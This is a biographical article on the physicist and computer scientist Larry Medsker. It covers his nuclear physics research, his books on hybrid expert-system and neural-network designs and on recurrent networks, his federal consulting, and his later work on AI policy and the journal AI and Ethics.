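# Larry Medsker: from nuclear physics and hybrid neural systems to AI ethics and policy

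## Training in physics and a career across universities

Larry R. Medsker is an American physicist and computer scientist. He wrote or edited four books on neural networks and related systems between 1994 and 2000, co-founded the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2020, and from 2023 chaired the US technology policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). He started in nuclear physics and later worked at a telephone company's laboratory and a conservation charity. His career is of interest mainly because he worked on AI in two periods when the term meant quite different things. In the 1980s it mostly meant rules that people wrote by hand, and in the 1990s he turned to networks that learn from examples. He later took up the question of how governments and companies should use such systems.

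Medsker (2024), in a curriculum vitae from September of that year, gives his posts as follows. Several of them overlap.

| Years | Institution | Post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1971–73 | Argonne National Laboratory | Nuclear information research associate |
| 1973–75 | University of Pennsylvania | Research associate, physics |
| 1975–80 | Florida State University | Assistant professor, physics |
| 1980–83 | Bell Laboratories | Member of technical staff |
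| 1981–82 | Fordham University | Associate professor, mathematics and computer science |
| 1982–86 | New Jersey Institute of Technology | Associate professor, computer and information science |
| 1985–88 | Purdue School of Science, Indianapolis | Associate professor, computer and information science; also visiting at Butler University, 1985–86 |
| 1988–2005 | American University | Associate professor, then professor; chair of computer science (1989–92) and of physics (2000–01); associate dean (2001–03) |
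| 2005–15 | Siena College | Dean of science (2005–08); on leave (2008–10); professor (2010–15) |
| 2008–10 | George Washington University | Visiting professor |
| 2012 on | George Washington University | Research professor of physics; founding director of the data science master's program (2015–18) |
| 2023 on | University of Vermont | Research professor of physics |

### Nuclear physics

Medsker earned his first degree, in chemistry, from Indiana University in 1965. He stayed at Indiana but switched to physics, earning a master's degree in 1967 and a doctorate in 1971. After two years at Argonne on a National Research Council fellowship, he joined a nuclear physics group at Pennsylvania. He then founded his own group at Florida State's accelerator laboratory, where he supervised three doctoral students and co-led a $1.5 million grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF). He reports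 publishing 60 refereed physics papers up to 1982.

One study, published well after Medsker had moved into computing, gives a fair idea of his physics research. In *112Cd from 110Cd(t,p)*, Medsker, Fortune, Zumbro and colleagues (1987) set out to map the energy levels of the nucleus cadmium-112. A nucleus can hold only certain amounts of extra energy, and these are its energy levels. Each level has a spin, its angular momentum, and a parity, which is positive or negative depending on how the level behaves under mirror reflection.

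The notation in the title describes a nuclear reaction in which a triton (t) strikes cadmium-110 and a proton (p) comes out. A triton is the nucleus of tritium, a rare radioactive form of hydrogen, and consists of one proton and two neutrons. If only the proton emerges, the two neutrons remain in the cadmium nucleus, turning cadmium-110 into cadmium-112.

The proton's energy shows which level the new nucleus is in. All the tritons arrive with the same energy, 15 million electronvolts (MeV) in this experiment, so a proton that leaves with 1 MeV less than the fastest ones has left roughly 1 MeV in the nucleus. The level's spin can be worked out from the angles at which the protons fly off, because their pattern depends on L, the orbital angular momentum that the two neutrons bring in. Cadmium-110 starts with no spin, and the neutrons normally enter as a pair whose own spins cancel, so L is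 the spin of the final level. The level's parity is positive if L is even and negative if L is odd. The team measured 29 of these patterns and compared them with the predictions of the distorted-wave Born approximation, a standard calculation that treats the transfer as a single step and the particles as waves that the nucleus bends.

Lalkovski and Kondev (2015) used the 1987 paper for the energies of all 34 levels they listed in *110Cd(t,p)*, an entry in the data file that nuclear physicists use as a common reference. They marked 11 of the 34 as unresolved clusters because the instrument blurred energies by about 0.025 MeV and could not separate levels closer together than that.

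### Bell Laboratories, energy policy and expert systems

In 1980 Medsker left Florida for Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, in Holmdel, New Jersey. He worked in systems engineering, where he planned telecommunications databases, assessed new computer technology and studied mathematical methods for allocating resources in computer networks. He taught programming at Fordham while at Bell, then went to the New Jersey Institute of Technology, where he organized research on databases in local area networks and received tenure in 1985.

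Medsker also did his first policy work in these years. In 1982 and 1983 he held a $20,400 NSF-funded residency at the National Audubon Society, the bird conservation charity, which wanted a way to test energy proposals. *Computer Modeling for Energy Policy Analysis* (Medsker and Beyea, 1984) presented the result, an interactive program called EPLAN that modeled how possible US policies would affect the country's energy consumption. EPLAN was a decision support system, a program that works out the consequences of a choice but leaves the decision to a person. It was built on Audubon's own model of energy demand. The paper also offered some guidelines for designing programs that give scientific support to policy analysis, which suggests that Medsker already saw designing them as a general problem.

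Later that year, Medsker (1984) brought the subject to a wider audience with *An interactive decision support system for energy policy analysis*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, the society's magazine. He would chair the ACM's policy committee some four decades later. His policy work since 2016 has been about what policy on computers should be, whereas with EPLAN he was using a computer to inform energy policy.

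Medsker began working on AI in Indianapolis, where he moved in 1985. He started with expert systems, which are programs that reach conclusions by applying if-then rules taken from human specialists. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviews a specialist and writes down the specialist's methods as rules. For example, if the rock is fractured and the question is how a pollutant spreads, then the program should not use a model that assumes uniform sand. The program starts with the facts of a case, finds rules whose "if" part fits them, adds the conclusions to its facts, and repeats until it has an answer. Anyone can then follow the chain of rules to see how the program reached its answer. The interviews are difficult because specialists often cannot put into words how they decide, and they may disagree with each other. Medsker published repeatedly on this problem over the next decade.

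At Butler University, Medsker and his colleague Judith Morrel founded a Center for Expert Systems, where students and faculty built systems with local businesses. The startup grant was $13,700, and a further $5,547 paid for an expert system to help people choose among groundwater models. In *Knowledge engineering and university-industry cooperation*, Medsker and Morrel (1989) described the successes and failures of three years of this work. They focused on the difficulty of deciding how far a university should go in transferring technology to companies, and recommended an approach aimed largely at small and medium-sized firms, departments of larger ones, and universities seeking to work with local industry.

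### American University and neural networks

Medsker spent 17 years at American University in Washington, his longest stay at any institution. As chair of computer science and information systems, he set out to turn a teaching department into one that also did research. He installed a local network and the campus's only UNIX computer laboratory, and started a weekend master's degree that educated more than ten cohorts.

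Neural networks first appear in the titles of his papers in 1990. A neural network is a program of connected numerical units that learns the strengths of its connections, called weights, from examples. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from other units by the weight of that connection, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. In the most common kind of training, the programmer shows the network an example, compares its output with the right answer, and has the computer adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. After training on many examples, the network can often handle cases that were not among them. Nobody has to interview a specialist, but the knowledge is stored in many weights, so it is much harder to see why the network gave a particular answer.

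In one of those 1990 papers, Medsker and several co-authors, including the neural network researcher Harold Szu, used both techniques to select primers for detecting DNA from the AIDS virus. Primers are short strands that mark where a laboratory copying reaction begins. The team combined an expert system with a neural network that groups similar inputs without being given the right answers. Medsker's books in the 1990s were about combinations like this.

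From 1997 to 1999 he also consulted for the US Department of Labor, helping to develop web-based expert systems that advised the public on their rights and obligations under selected labor regulations. Expert systems suit this task because regulations are already close to being sets of if-then rules. In the same years he advised the Federal Highway Administration on guidelines for checking neural networks in engineering applications. Neural networks are harder to check than expert systems because an engineer cannot read the rules from the weights.

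In 1999 Medsker moved back toward physics with a joint appointment, and he chaired the physics department the following year. In 2001 he and his students published papers on applying neural networks to physics and on independent component analysis, a method for separating a mixture of signals into its sources. He spent more and more of his remaining time at American on administration and new degrees, including a professional master's in science that he started with money from the Sloan Foundation. He also designed an honors course called "Machines Who Think and Feel."

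### Siena College and George Washington University

Siena College, a small college near Albany, New York, hired Medsker as dean of its School of Science in 2005. He went on leave to George Washington University in 2008 and returned in 2010 as a professor of computer science and physics and co-director of the Siena College Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Siena College lists the computer scientist Sharon Small as the institute's director from 2010, so the two probably shared the post, with Small having at least an equal part. Small also led the institute's $360,000 NSF grant for undergraduate research on AI and text analysis, with Medsker as co-investigator.

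Besides research, the institute's aims included better training for AI practitioners, practical guidance for government and business, and greater awareness of "ethical issues and societal impacts" in the use of AI, according to *SCIAI REU*, Siena College's page on the undergraduate program. A typical project would be a program that predicts events in society from public material on the web, which would need economists or specialists in disease as well as programmers. These stated aims do not establish how much work on ethics anyone at the institute did, but they show that the subject was part of Medsker's professional surroundings some years before he held any post in AI policy.

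In 2015 he became founding director of George Washington University's new master's program in data science, which draws useful conclusions from large collections of data. Six departments ran the program jointly: statistics, mathematics, physics, economics, geography and political science. DiConsiglio (2016) reported in *Big Data, Big Opportunities* that it had 44 students in its first year and ten professors contributing from their own fields. The students learned data mining (finding patterns in large datasets), machine learning, and the programming languages Python and R, then applied them to problems such as reading public opinion from Twitter posts.

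Medsker ran the program and helped design it, though DiConsiglio calls the mathematician Yongwu Rong a lead designer. In George Washington University's *New Data Science Program Meets Growing Workforce Demand* (2016), Medsker explained the main decision behind it: the planners had "carefully designed a complete set of data science courses" rather than simply combining courses that departments already taught. He also thought students needed to know a field in which to apply their techniques, so the program's shorter certificate combined two core courses with two electives in areas like astrophysics or economics. Its credits counted toward the master's degree. He and the consultant Brian Wright recruited data professionals and company heads for an advisory board that would mentor students and help them find jobs. Neither account of the program lists ethics among its subjects. The degree continued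 long after his directorship ended. George Washington University's *2026 Data Science Newsletter* (2026) marks the program's tenth anniversary and calls the master's its cornerstone.

Medsker also did research on physics teaching. At American University he had developed a "studio classroom" for up to 63 students, who sat nine to a table and worked in groups of up to three instead of listening to a lecture. George Washington had a similar format. *Interactive Teaching Model Transforms Undergraduate Physics at GW* (Parmley, 2009) describes how the physicist Gerald Feldman introduced SCALE-UP there in 2008, replacing most of the lecturing with discussion questions, short experiments and computer simulations. Feldman reported that these students outscored those in ordinary sections, though an instructor's early results from one course are weak evidence. Medsker later published with Feldman, including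 a 2013 classification of introductory physics problems, and the two shared in a $500,000 NSF grant to study how universities overcome the difficulties of teaching this way.

That collaboration helps explain why Medsker became a research professor of physics at George Washington in 2012 while still at Siena, which he left three years later. A research professorship is usually tied to particular projects and carries few of an ordinary professor's duties, so a person can hold one alongside a full-time job elsewhere. In 2013 he was leading a $640,000 scholarship program at Siena and was co-investigator on another, for mathematics and physics students, at George Washington.

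The same thing happened when he joined Vermont in 2023. One profile from George Mason University, where he is affiliate faculty, lists him as research professor of physics at both George Washington and Vermont. AIhub's *Larry Medsker*, a more recent biography, names only Vermont and George Mason. At Vermont he again works on how students learn physics. The University of Vermont's profile, *Larry Medsker*, emphasizes the courses that take students from physics into engineering.

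## Books on hybrid systems and recurrent neural networks

Most of Medsker's writing in the 1990s was about combining expert systems with neural networks, because each is weak roughly where the other is strong. An expert system's rules are easy to read, unlike a network's weights, but they cover only the cases that someone thought of.

McGarry, Wermter and MacIntyre (1999), in *Hybrid Neural Systems*, use an alarm to illustrate the trouble with rules. One rule turns the alarm on if the temperature is above 60 and rising, or if it is above 70. Someone has to write another rule for 65 and falling, and a dozen sensors produce far more combinations than anyone will write down. Most expert systems therefore work well on the cases their rules cover and fail abruptly on new ones.

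Networks cope better with noisy or missing data, because the output depends on many weights at once and one bad number seldom changes it. But training can take a long time without reaching an acceptable result, and the same network can give different answers if training starts from different random weights. Adding knowledge later is also awkward, because a finished network trained only on new examples may start getting the old ones wrong, a problem called catastrophic interference.

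### Three books on combining techniques

Medsker published two books on these technologies in 1994. He wrote one of them, *Design and Development of Expert Systems and Neural Networks*, with Jay Liebowitz, a specialist in expert systems.

The other book, *Hybrid Neural Network and Expert Systems* (Medsker, 1994), is about combining neural networks with expert systems. It begins with the basics and a set of models for integration, and ends with guidelines and a chapter on development tools. The five case studies in between cover designing window glazing, monitoring a nuclear plant, controlling chemical tanks, interpreting images and recognizing multiple targets. They fill more than half of the book's 240 pages, and other people wrote at least four of them.

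A year later, in *Hybrid Intelligent Systems*, Medsker (1995) extended the approach to five technologies by adding fuzzy logic, genetic algorithms and case-based reasoning. Fuzzy logic allows a statement to be partly true. A temperature of 65 might count as "hot" to degree 0.5, so an alarm rule applies in part instead of switching on at an exact temperature. A genetic algorithm starts with many candidate solutions, combines and alters the better ones, and repeats. Developers can use one to search for a good network layout instead of relying on trial and error. Case-based reasoning finds a similar past case and adapts its solution to the new one. The book opens with a summary of the five technologies. Each later chapter covers a different combination, and four chapters include detailed case studies of working systems.

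### Five ways to join the parts

Medsker and David Bailey set out their integration models in a 1992 chapter, *Models and Guidelines for Integrating Expert Systems and Neural Networks*. They had already taught the subject together, and Medsker lists two joint tutorials from 1991, one of them at the national AI conference in Anaheim. McGarry and colleagues credit the scheme to Medsker alone and call it probably the earliest of its kind. They describe five models, and the practical gains and costs follow from how each one works:

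| Model | How it works | Gain | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stand-alone | The expert system and the network run separately and exchange nothing | Both are simple to build, and people can compare their answers | Neither makes up for the other's weakness |
| Transformational | Developers build the system both as rules and as a network to find the more efficient form | Only one program needs maintenance afterwards | Developers do the work twice, and the final program has the strengths of only one technique |
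| Loosely coupled | One part writes its results to a file, which the other part reads | Developers can use existing software and replace either part | Passing files is slow, and a file can be out of date |
| Tightly coupled | The parts exchange results through shared memory | Exchange is fast, so each part can use the other's latest results | A change to one part can break the other |
| Fully integrated | The parts share memory so closely that they form one structure | Nothing needs copying, and training can adjust the rules | It is the hardest to build and test |

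An invented example makes the last three easier to compare. A company wants to know whether to put an employee on a project. A network takes three skill scores, 0.8 for programming, 0.6 for statistics and 0.4 for writing, and multiplies them by weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 that it learned from past projects. The total is the employee's suitability:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.40 + 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.66

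The expert system contains the rule "if suitability is at least 0.6, then recommend the employee." Since 0.66 is above the threshold, the program recommends the employee.

Now suppose a manager corrects the programming score from 0.8 to 0.4, which lowers the suitability to 0.46. In a loosely coupled system, the file still contains 0.66, so the expert system keeps recommending the employee until someone runs the network again and replaces the file. In a tightly coupled system, the network and the expert system share memory, so the recommendation disappears as soon as the network recalculates and the rule applies to 0.46. But if a programmer changes how the network stores its scores, the expert system may stop working.

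In a fully integrated system, the rule could become part of the network, as a final unit that outputs 1 if the total reaches 0.6. Training can then change the threshold too. If employees with scores just above 0.6 did badly on past projects, training might raise the threshold to 0.7, and the original score of 0.66 would no longer be enough. The new rule may well be better, but it would differ from the one the company wrote.

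McGarry and colleagues argue that the scheme's stand-alone and transformational systems are not strictly hybrids, because neither has two different parts working together. They also point out that the scheme covers how closely the parts are coupled but not how they are arranged, so a system in which a network supplies scores to rules gets the same label as one in which rules choose the data for a network. Both objections seem right, though a developer deciding between a file and shared memory would still find the scheme useful.

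By 1999 some researchers were converting knowledge from rules to neural networks and back, which the transformational model, as McGarry and colleagues describe it, does not cover. They give the example of KBCNN, a system that turned rules for recognizing promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, into a neural network. Training the network on examples exposed gaps in the rules, and the system could turn the corrected network back into rules.

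### Systems he helped to build

Medsker also worked on hybrid systems himself. *Employee skills analysis using a hybrid neural network and expert system* (Labate and Medsker, 1993) describes a real program for the kind of decision in the invented example. Labate and Medsker trained a neural network to recognize patterns in an employee database, and an expert system combined the network's results with rules to recommend staff for projects.

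The rules in such a system explain only the last step. A manager can see that an employee scored above the threshold, but not why the network gave that score. If a company had always given its best projects to people from one department, a network might learn to treat the department as a sign of skill, and nobody would discover this by reading the rules.

In the work on DNA primers, information passed in the other direction, from rules to a network. The AIDS virus mutates, so the team did not know the exact DNA sequence that a primer had to match. Benachenhou, Cader and colleagues (1990), in *Neural networks for computing invariant clustering of a large open set*, explain that a rule-based system generated a large set of candidate primers, which they needed to narrow to a smaller set. They grouped similar candidates and used one "leader" to represent each group.

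They used networks based on adaptive resonance theory (ART), which compare each new item with the existing leaders and start a new group if none is similar enough. In the standard version, ART-1, each new member removes from the leader any feature that the two do not share. A leader that has lost some of its chemical bases is no longer a usable primer, so the team used a variant, ART-4, that preserves the leader as the group grows. The change is small, but it is the closest Medsker's hybrid work comes to a new network method. He was the fourth of six authors, so it is unclear how much of it was his.

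### Federal consulting, 1997 to 1999

Medsker's consulting for the Department of Labor shows how much work rule-based systems take even in a favorable case. Roland Droitsch, the department's deputy assistant secretary for policy, wrote in *Elaws* (1999) that the department administers more than 180 laws. The paper is about the department's web-based expert systems, which it called elaws. Droitsch wrote two papers with Medsker about the department's systems. Medsker also lists three Labor grants from 1997 to 1999, totaling almost $240,000, for web-based expert systems, help desk technology and data mining.

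Each elaws program, or "adviser," asks the user questions and applies the law to the answers. For example, the Family and Medical Leave Act generally covers a private employer only if it has at least 50 employees, so an adviser can ask about the size of the company and stop if it is too small. Route Fifty's *Web site supplies tailor-made law data for business* (1998) reported that the department first built the site from linked web pages, but found them difficult to maintain and switched to a tool that let staff write rules in plain English. By July 1999 there were 16 advisers, covering the regulations the public asked about most, according to Nextgov's *Labor upgrades work-related legal advice site* (1999).

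Droitsch explained in Route Fifty's *Labor will expand use of online expert advisers* (2002) that creating an online adviser took about a year, $100,000 and a team of about five professionals. That is a lot of work for a subject whose rules are already written down.

The advisers were popular, although the figures conflict. Droitsch told Route Fifty (2002) in September that people were using them nearly 8 million times a year. In March the same outlet had reported more than 1.8 million uses a month, or over 21 million a year. On either figure, elaws probably reached more people than anything else Medsker worked on. Droitsch also said in September that the department was evaluating fuzzy logic and case-based reasoning, two of the techniques Medsker had added in his 1995 book, for future advisers.

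His work for the Federal Highway Administration was about checking neural networks. Engineers divide this into verification, which means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation, which means checking that it does the job people need it for. A program can pass verification and still fail validation if the specification was wrong.

An engineer can do much of this for an expert system by examining its rules. A draft handbook from the Federal Highway Administration includes methods for proving that a set of rules is complete, so that every combination of inputs gets an answer, and consistent, so that no two rules contradict each other. When the agency's staff tried the methods with pen and paper on PAMEX, a 327-rule system for maintaining asphalt roads, they found programming errors that neither its developers nor its users knew about.

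For a neural network, the usual alternative is to test it statistically, by keeping some examples out of the training data and measuring how often the network gets them wrong. This works only if the examples resemble the cases the network will handle later. A network trained on roads in Florida might do well on other Florida roads but badly on roads that freeze in winter.

Medsker was one of several people working on this problem in the late 1990s. *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*, by Nabney, Paven and colleagues, presents guidelines they developed at Aston University in Britain with Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies ships. They tried the guidelines on two applications and concluded that statistical assessment was practical but the field needed more standardization. Medsker lists no paper from his own work on the highway guidelines, so it is hard to tell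 what he contributed. There were still no standards for checking neural networks when NASA later commissioned a guide, *Methods and Procedures for the Verification and Validation of Artificial Neural Networks*. In 2007, *Guidance for the verification and validation of neural networks*, by Pullum, Taylor and Darrah, supplemented an existing standard for ordinary software.

### Recurrent neural networks

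For the last of the four books, Medsker and Jain (2000) turned to networks that process sequences. An ordinary network treats each input separately. Given the word "bank," it produces the same output whether the previous word was "river" or "savings." A recurrent neural network feeds its earlier internal state back in, so past inputs affect later outputs. In its simplest form:

h(t) = f(Wx(t) + Uh(t−1))

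Here x(t) is the input at step t and h(t) is the network's state after that step. W is the weight on the input, U is the weight on the previous state, and f is a function that usually keeps the result within a fixed range. To make the arithmetic easy, let f leave its input unchanged, and let W = 1, U = 0.5 and the starting state be 0. If the first input is 1 and the second is 0, then:

h(1) = 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1

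h(2) = 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The second input is 0, so the state of 0.5 comes entirely from the first input. This is the network's memory. It fades quickly. If the inputs stay at 0, the state halves at every step and is about 0.001 after ten steps. Training has the same problem. To adjust the weights, the computer has to calculate how much each earlier step contributed to a later error, and for distant steps the result shrinks toward zero. Researchers call this the vanishing gradient problem.

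One of the 13 chapters in *Recurrent Neural Networks: Design and Applications* is about a partial remedy called a NARX network, which feeds back outputs from several earlier steps directly. This gives old information a shorter route. With a direct connection from three steps back, for instance, information can cross nine steps in three multiplications. If the weight is 0.5, three multiplications leave 0.125 of the information, compared with about 0.002 after nine.

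Medsker wrote the introduction with S. Unadkat and M. Ciocoiu, and his students helped with the editing. Other contributors wrote the research chapters, which cover subjects from optimization and language learning to robot behavior. The book is a good record of what various specialists were doing in 2000, but most of its technical ideas are not Medsker's.

None of its chapter or section titles mentions long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent design that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. LIMSWiki's *Recurrent neural network* includes it among the main developments in the history of these networks. An LSTM has a separate memory, and learned "gates" control what enters it, what stays and what comes out. In the example above, the network can keep U close to 1 for as long as it needs a piece of information. In the 2010s LSTMs became the usual recurrent networks for speech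 recognition and translation.

### Synthesis and later influence

The books mostly synthesize existing work. *Design and development of hybrid neural network and expert systems* (Medsker, 1994), a conference paper from the same period, "summarizes the progress" in the field, by Medsker's own description. He also did much to organize the field, guest-editing a 1991 journal issue on combining the two technologies and founding the International Neural Network Society's special interest group on hybrid intelligence, which he chaired from 1993 to 2002. His most original contribution was probably the set of integration models, which gave developers a vocabulary for choices they already faced. Even McGarry and colleagues, who wanted to replace the models, started from them. They were not entirely outsiders, since one of them, MacIntyre, had already written a paper with Medsker and later founded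 *AI and Ethics* with him.

*Recurrent Neural Networks* (2000) is the most cited of these books, with 657 citing works in one index. They include two papers by Goh and Mandic, from 2004 and 2007, on training recurrent networks that use complex numbers. People often cite an edited book as a general reference for its subject, so the total is better evidence of the book's usefulness than of any effect Medsker's introduction had on how people built networks.

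Research on hybrids continued after his books, though the emphasis changed. Sahin (2012), in *Hybrid expert systems*, surveyed 91 articles from 1988 to 2010 and found growth mainly in neuro-fuzzy and rough neural systems. Neuro-fuzzy systems use a network to learn fuzzy rules from data, including the degree to which a given temperature counts as "hot". Rough neural systems combine networks with rough sets, a way of reasoning about cases that look identical in the available data. Both reduce how much people have to write by hand.

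Researchers still combine neural networks with exact rules. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2 (2025) solves geometry problems with a language model that suggests points or lines to add to a diagram and a rule-based program that works out what follows from them. It solved 84% of the geometry problems set at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2000 to 2024. The network supplies ideas that would be hard to write as rules, and the rules make sure that each step is valid. Medsker was recommending this division of labor in 1994, although nothing suggests that AlphaGeometry 2's developers got the idea from him.

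After 2017, the transformer, which compares all the words in a passage directly, replaced recurrent networks as the leading method in language processing. A recurrent network must finish one step before starting the next, so it is slower to train on large amounts of text. But its state stays the same size however long the text is, while a transformer stores more as the text grows. Some recent language models therefore use both. In Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025), about three quarters of the layers carry a recurrent state forward, and the rest use the transformer's method.

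## The move into AI policy and ethics, 2016 to 2021

By his own account, Medsker was interested in how AI affects people long before he held a post in AI policy. In September 2020, he and two colleagues wrote an editorial for the first issue of *AI and Ethics* that included a short history of each editor's career. Medsker's history starts with physics, computer science and hybrid systems. According to the editorial, his concern with "the nature of humans and machines" and with AI's effects on society had grown over the previous two decades, which would date the change to around 2000, the year of his book on recurrent networks.

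Medsker's publications from 2000 to 2015 give little sign of a move into AI policy and ethics. He lists 13 refereed articles from that period. Judging by their titles, most are about neural networks, signal separation or physics teaching, and none seems to be about AI's effects on people. *On the Growing Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (1988), written with B. Humpert, sounds closer to the subject, but it appeared in a physics journal and may be about AI's impact on physics.

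Medsker probably thought and taught about AI ethics for years before he wrote much about it. His honors course "Machines Who Think and Feel" dates from his time at American University, which he left in 2005, though he does not give the year of the course. He later co-directed a doctoral program in human-technology collaboration at George Washington.

Medsker began publishing on AI policy and ethics in 2016, when he and three co-authors wrote a symposium paper on designing "moral autonomous vehicles." A self-driving car might face a crash in which it can protect either its passenger or a pedestrian, and someone has to decide in advance what it should do.

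### A policy column for AI researchers

In the same year Medsker became public policy officer of the ACM's Special Interest Group on Artificial Intelligence (SIGAI). In October Medsker (2016), in *Public Policy Post*, opened the policy section of the group's blog with a few items of federal research news and a request for contributions. A column in the group's newsletter, *AI Matters*, followed, and in its first installment Medsker (2017), in *AI Policy*, set out four aims:

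- find outside groups with an interest in AI policy
- encourage SIGAI members to work with them
- pass on policy ideas through the newsletter
- start discussions by posting on the blog on the 1st and 15th of each month

Much of the column is news, summaries of other people's reports and questions for readers, so an item is not necessarily Medsker's opinion. Taking positions was not one of the column's aims.

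Medsker gave his own views in places. In the next installment, also called *AI Policy*, Medsker (2017) doubted the common reassurance that new jobs would replace those lost to AI. He asked whether this was "a rationalization," since AI was spreading much faster than the machines of the industrial revolution. He cited an estimate that half of US employment was at high risk of automation, and called for policies on education, what counts as employment, and alternative economic systems.

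He also learned how cautious a professional society can be. In January 2017 President Trump suspended visas for nationals of seven countries, and SIGAI's officers wanted to respond. The draft that Medsker posted for comment, which survives in ACM SIGAI's *Science & Technology Policy Forum*, asked the administration not to harm scientists or their work and pointed members to a protest march. The version the group sent up for approval left out both the request and the march, and consisted mostly of a quotation from the ACM's existing statement on scientific freedom.

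### What to explain about a neural network

The group sent that version to USACM, the ACM's US public policy council, which Medsker joined in 2017. That May, USACM and its European counterpart published seven principles for algorithms that help make decisions about people. USACM then started drafting answers to common questions and asked SIGAI for help. One draft answer compared an algorithm to a recipe that runs the same way every time. Another explained that people cannot always interpret machine learning, because a model may use an enormous amount of data.

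In a post that summer, ACM SIGAI's *Algorithms and Algorithmic Transparency*, Medsker asked in what sense a neural network is an algorithm at all. The training procedure certainly is one. In its simplest form, the computer changes each weight by this rule:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The slope is how fast the error rises as the weight rises, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. If the weight is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1 and the slope is 2, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.3. Anyone can learn this rule, but it is the same whether the network screens loan applications or detects tumors, so it doesn't explain why a bank turned someone down.

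Medsker thought policymakers should look at the choices people make when they build a particular system, including the data and how to clean it, the inputs, the number of units and layers, the measure of error, and how to test the result. He called the biases in this process "the aspects with serious policy consequences." For example, a bank that trains a network on its past loans knows only whether the people it lent to repaid. If it always refused applicants from one neighborhood, the network has no examples of people there repaying. An outsider could discover this gap from a description of the data but not from the training rule.

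This is sound advice, and it seems to reflect Medsker's experience advising highway engineers on checking neural networks. But a rejected applicant may know exactly how the bank chose its data and still not know why the network scored this application so low, because that depends on the trained weights. The joint principles encourage institutions to explain "the specific decisions" as well as the procedure, but Medsker's post offers no way to explain those decisions.

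Medsker knew that people mean different things by "explanation". Earlier that summer he had recommended an article by the computer scientist Edward Felten, who separates four complaints about algorithms: the method is kept secret, the method is too complicated, the result makes no sense, or using the algorithm is unjust. Disclosing the data and design choices deals with secrecy and can expose injustice, but it does much less about complexity.

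### From a neural network journal to *AI and Ethics*

The new journal grew out of Medsker's technical work. In December 1994, he and John MacIntyre, with two co-authors, presented a paper in Cambridge, England, on neural networks and expert systems as "complementary technologies that can work together." MacIntyre had moved from industry to academia and earned a doctorate by applying neural networks to engineering problems. He became editor-in-chief of the journal *Neural Computing & Applications* in 1996, and Medsker became its North American editor the following year. Medsker later edited a special issue on data that change over time.

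Rachel Moriarty, an editor at the publisher Springer Nature, worked with both men on that journal, and the three of them came up with the idea of another on ethics. The University of Sunderland, where MacIntyre was a pro vice chancellor, announced the new journal in October 2020 in *Exploring the benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The journal had taken five years to prepare and had an editorial board of around 100 people. Planning must therefore have begun in about 2015, before Medsker had his SIGAI post, which lends some support to his claim that his interest was not new.

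The three explained their reasons in the opening editorial, *Past the tipping point?* They recalled that in the 1990s neural networks were a clever technique with few practical uses. By 2020 they could hardly think of an industry without AI. New technologies usually hurt somebody, as the printing press did when it put many craftsmen out of work. The editors thought AI might be exceptional because it was spreading so quickly and could do so much damage. They wanted AI researchers to stop and ask whether they should do something just because they can.

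The editors wanted a debate about AI like the one that followed when scientists learned to edit genes and work on human embryos. That worldwide debate was about whether, when and how anyone should use these techniques, and the editors thought it had made good progress, including "significant elements of self-regulation" by scientists.

Genetics is a mixed precedent, however. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited. Most scientists in the field considered this unacceptable, but their opposition had not stopped him. His colleagues condemned him afterwards, but it was a Chinese court that sent him to prison.

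The editors also wrote that AI raises questions about work, privacy, freedom, fairness and "perhaps our very existence," and insisted that this was true even if it sounded dramatic. They did not explain how AI might threaten human existence. They noted that Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking had expressed fears about AI, while others saw no need to worry. Medsker had put his name to the view that the danger deserved urgent debate, but he had not argued how likely it was.

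In its *Aims and scope*, *AI and Ethics* promised to consider how the research it published might be misused, for example in weapons or biased facial recognition. The editors hoped to reach developers, lawmakers and the public as well as academics.

The journal *AI and Ethics* grew quickly. Its first issue had at most 130 pages, while its fourth volume, for 2024, ran to page 1,588, according to the journal's *Volumes and issues*. Special issues covered subjects such as exaggerated claims about AI, how to evaluate its trustworthiness, and diversity in the field. Springer Nature counted 949,878 downloads in 2023 and 2.1 million in 2025. Interest in AI was rising everywhere in those years, so the growth was not due only to the editors, and we cannot tell from downloads whether any developer or lawmaker acted on an article.

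The median time to a first decision fell from nine days to four. Outside reviewers usually need weeks, so the editors themselves are probably rejecting a large share of submissions.

### The dispute over self-regulation

In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left the company after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said she had resigned, while Gebru said she had been fired. Medsker responded on the SIGAI blog under a heading that put "Big Tech" alongside "Big Tobacco" and "Big Oil."

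In *AI Policy Matters*, a column that reprinted the post, Medsker (2021) argued that public and community pressure "may be quicker and more acceptable" than regulation. Despite the heading, he did not ask for new laws. He thought companies would want a reputation for behaving ethically. Ideally, people working on AI ethics would form national and global communities that "self-regulate on AI ethical issues," as he thought people in medicine and cybersecurity did. He mentioned "a variety of reasons" for preferring this but did not list them.

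In an interview in the same column, Medsker called regulation "of course important," and in 2017 he had listed a need for laws among the consequences of AI. Another post, from early 2021, on facial recognition shows more clearly what he wanted from the profession. Some researchers claim to read a person's character or criminality from a photograph, and Medsker noted that critics call them "machine-assisted phrenologists," after the discredited practice of judging character from the shape of the skull. He complained that journals and conferences kept publishing this "bad science."

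Medsker disagreed with people who think researchers should study whatever they like because the public can refuse to use the results. He said that genetics, biomedicine and cybersecurity all have limits, and that computing societies "can choose to disapprove research areas that cause harm." He listed four ways to prevent irresponsible research: pressure from peers, laws and regulations, the self-interest of institutions that fear bad publicity, and vigilance by journals, which he could exercise himself as an editor-in-chief.

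Events partly support his point about speed. In June 2020, Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition software about two weeks after the killing of George Floyd set off protests across the United States. The European Commission proposed an AI law in April 2021, but the law did not enter into force until August 2024. Amazon, however, was free to end its suspension at any time.

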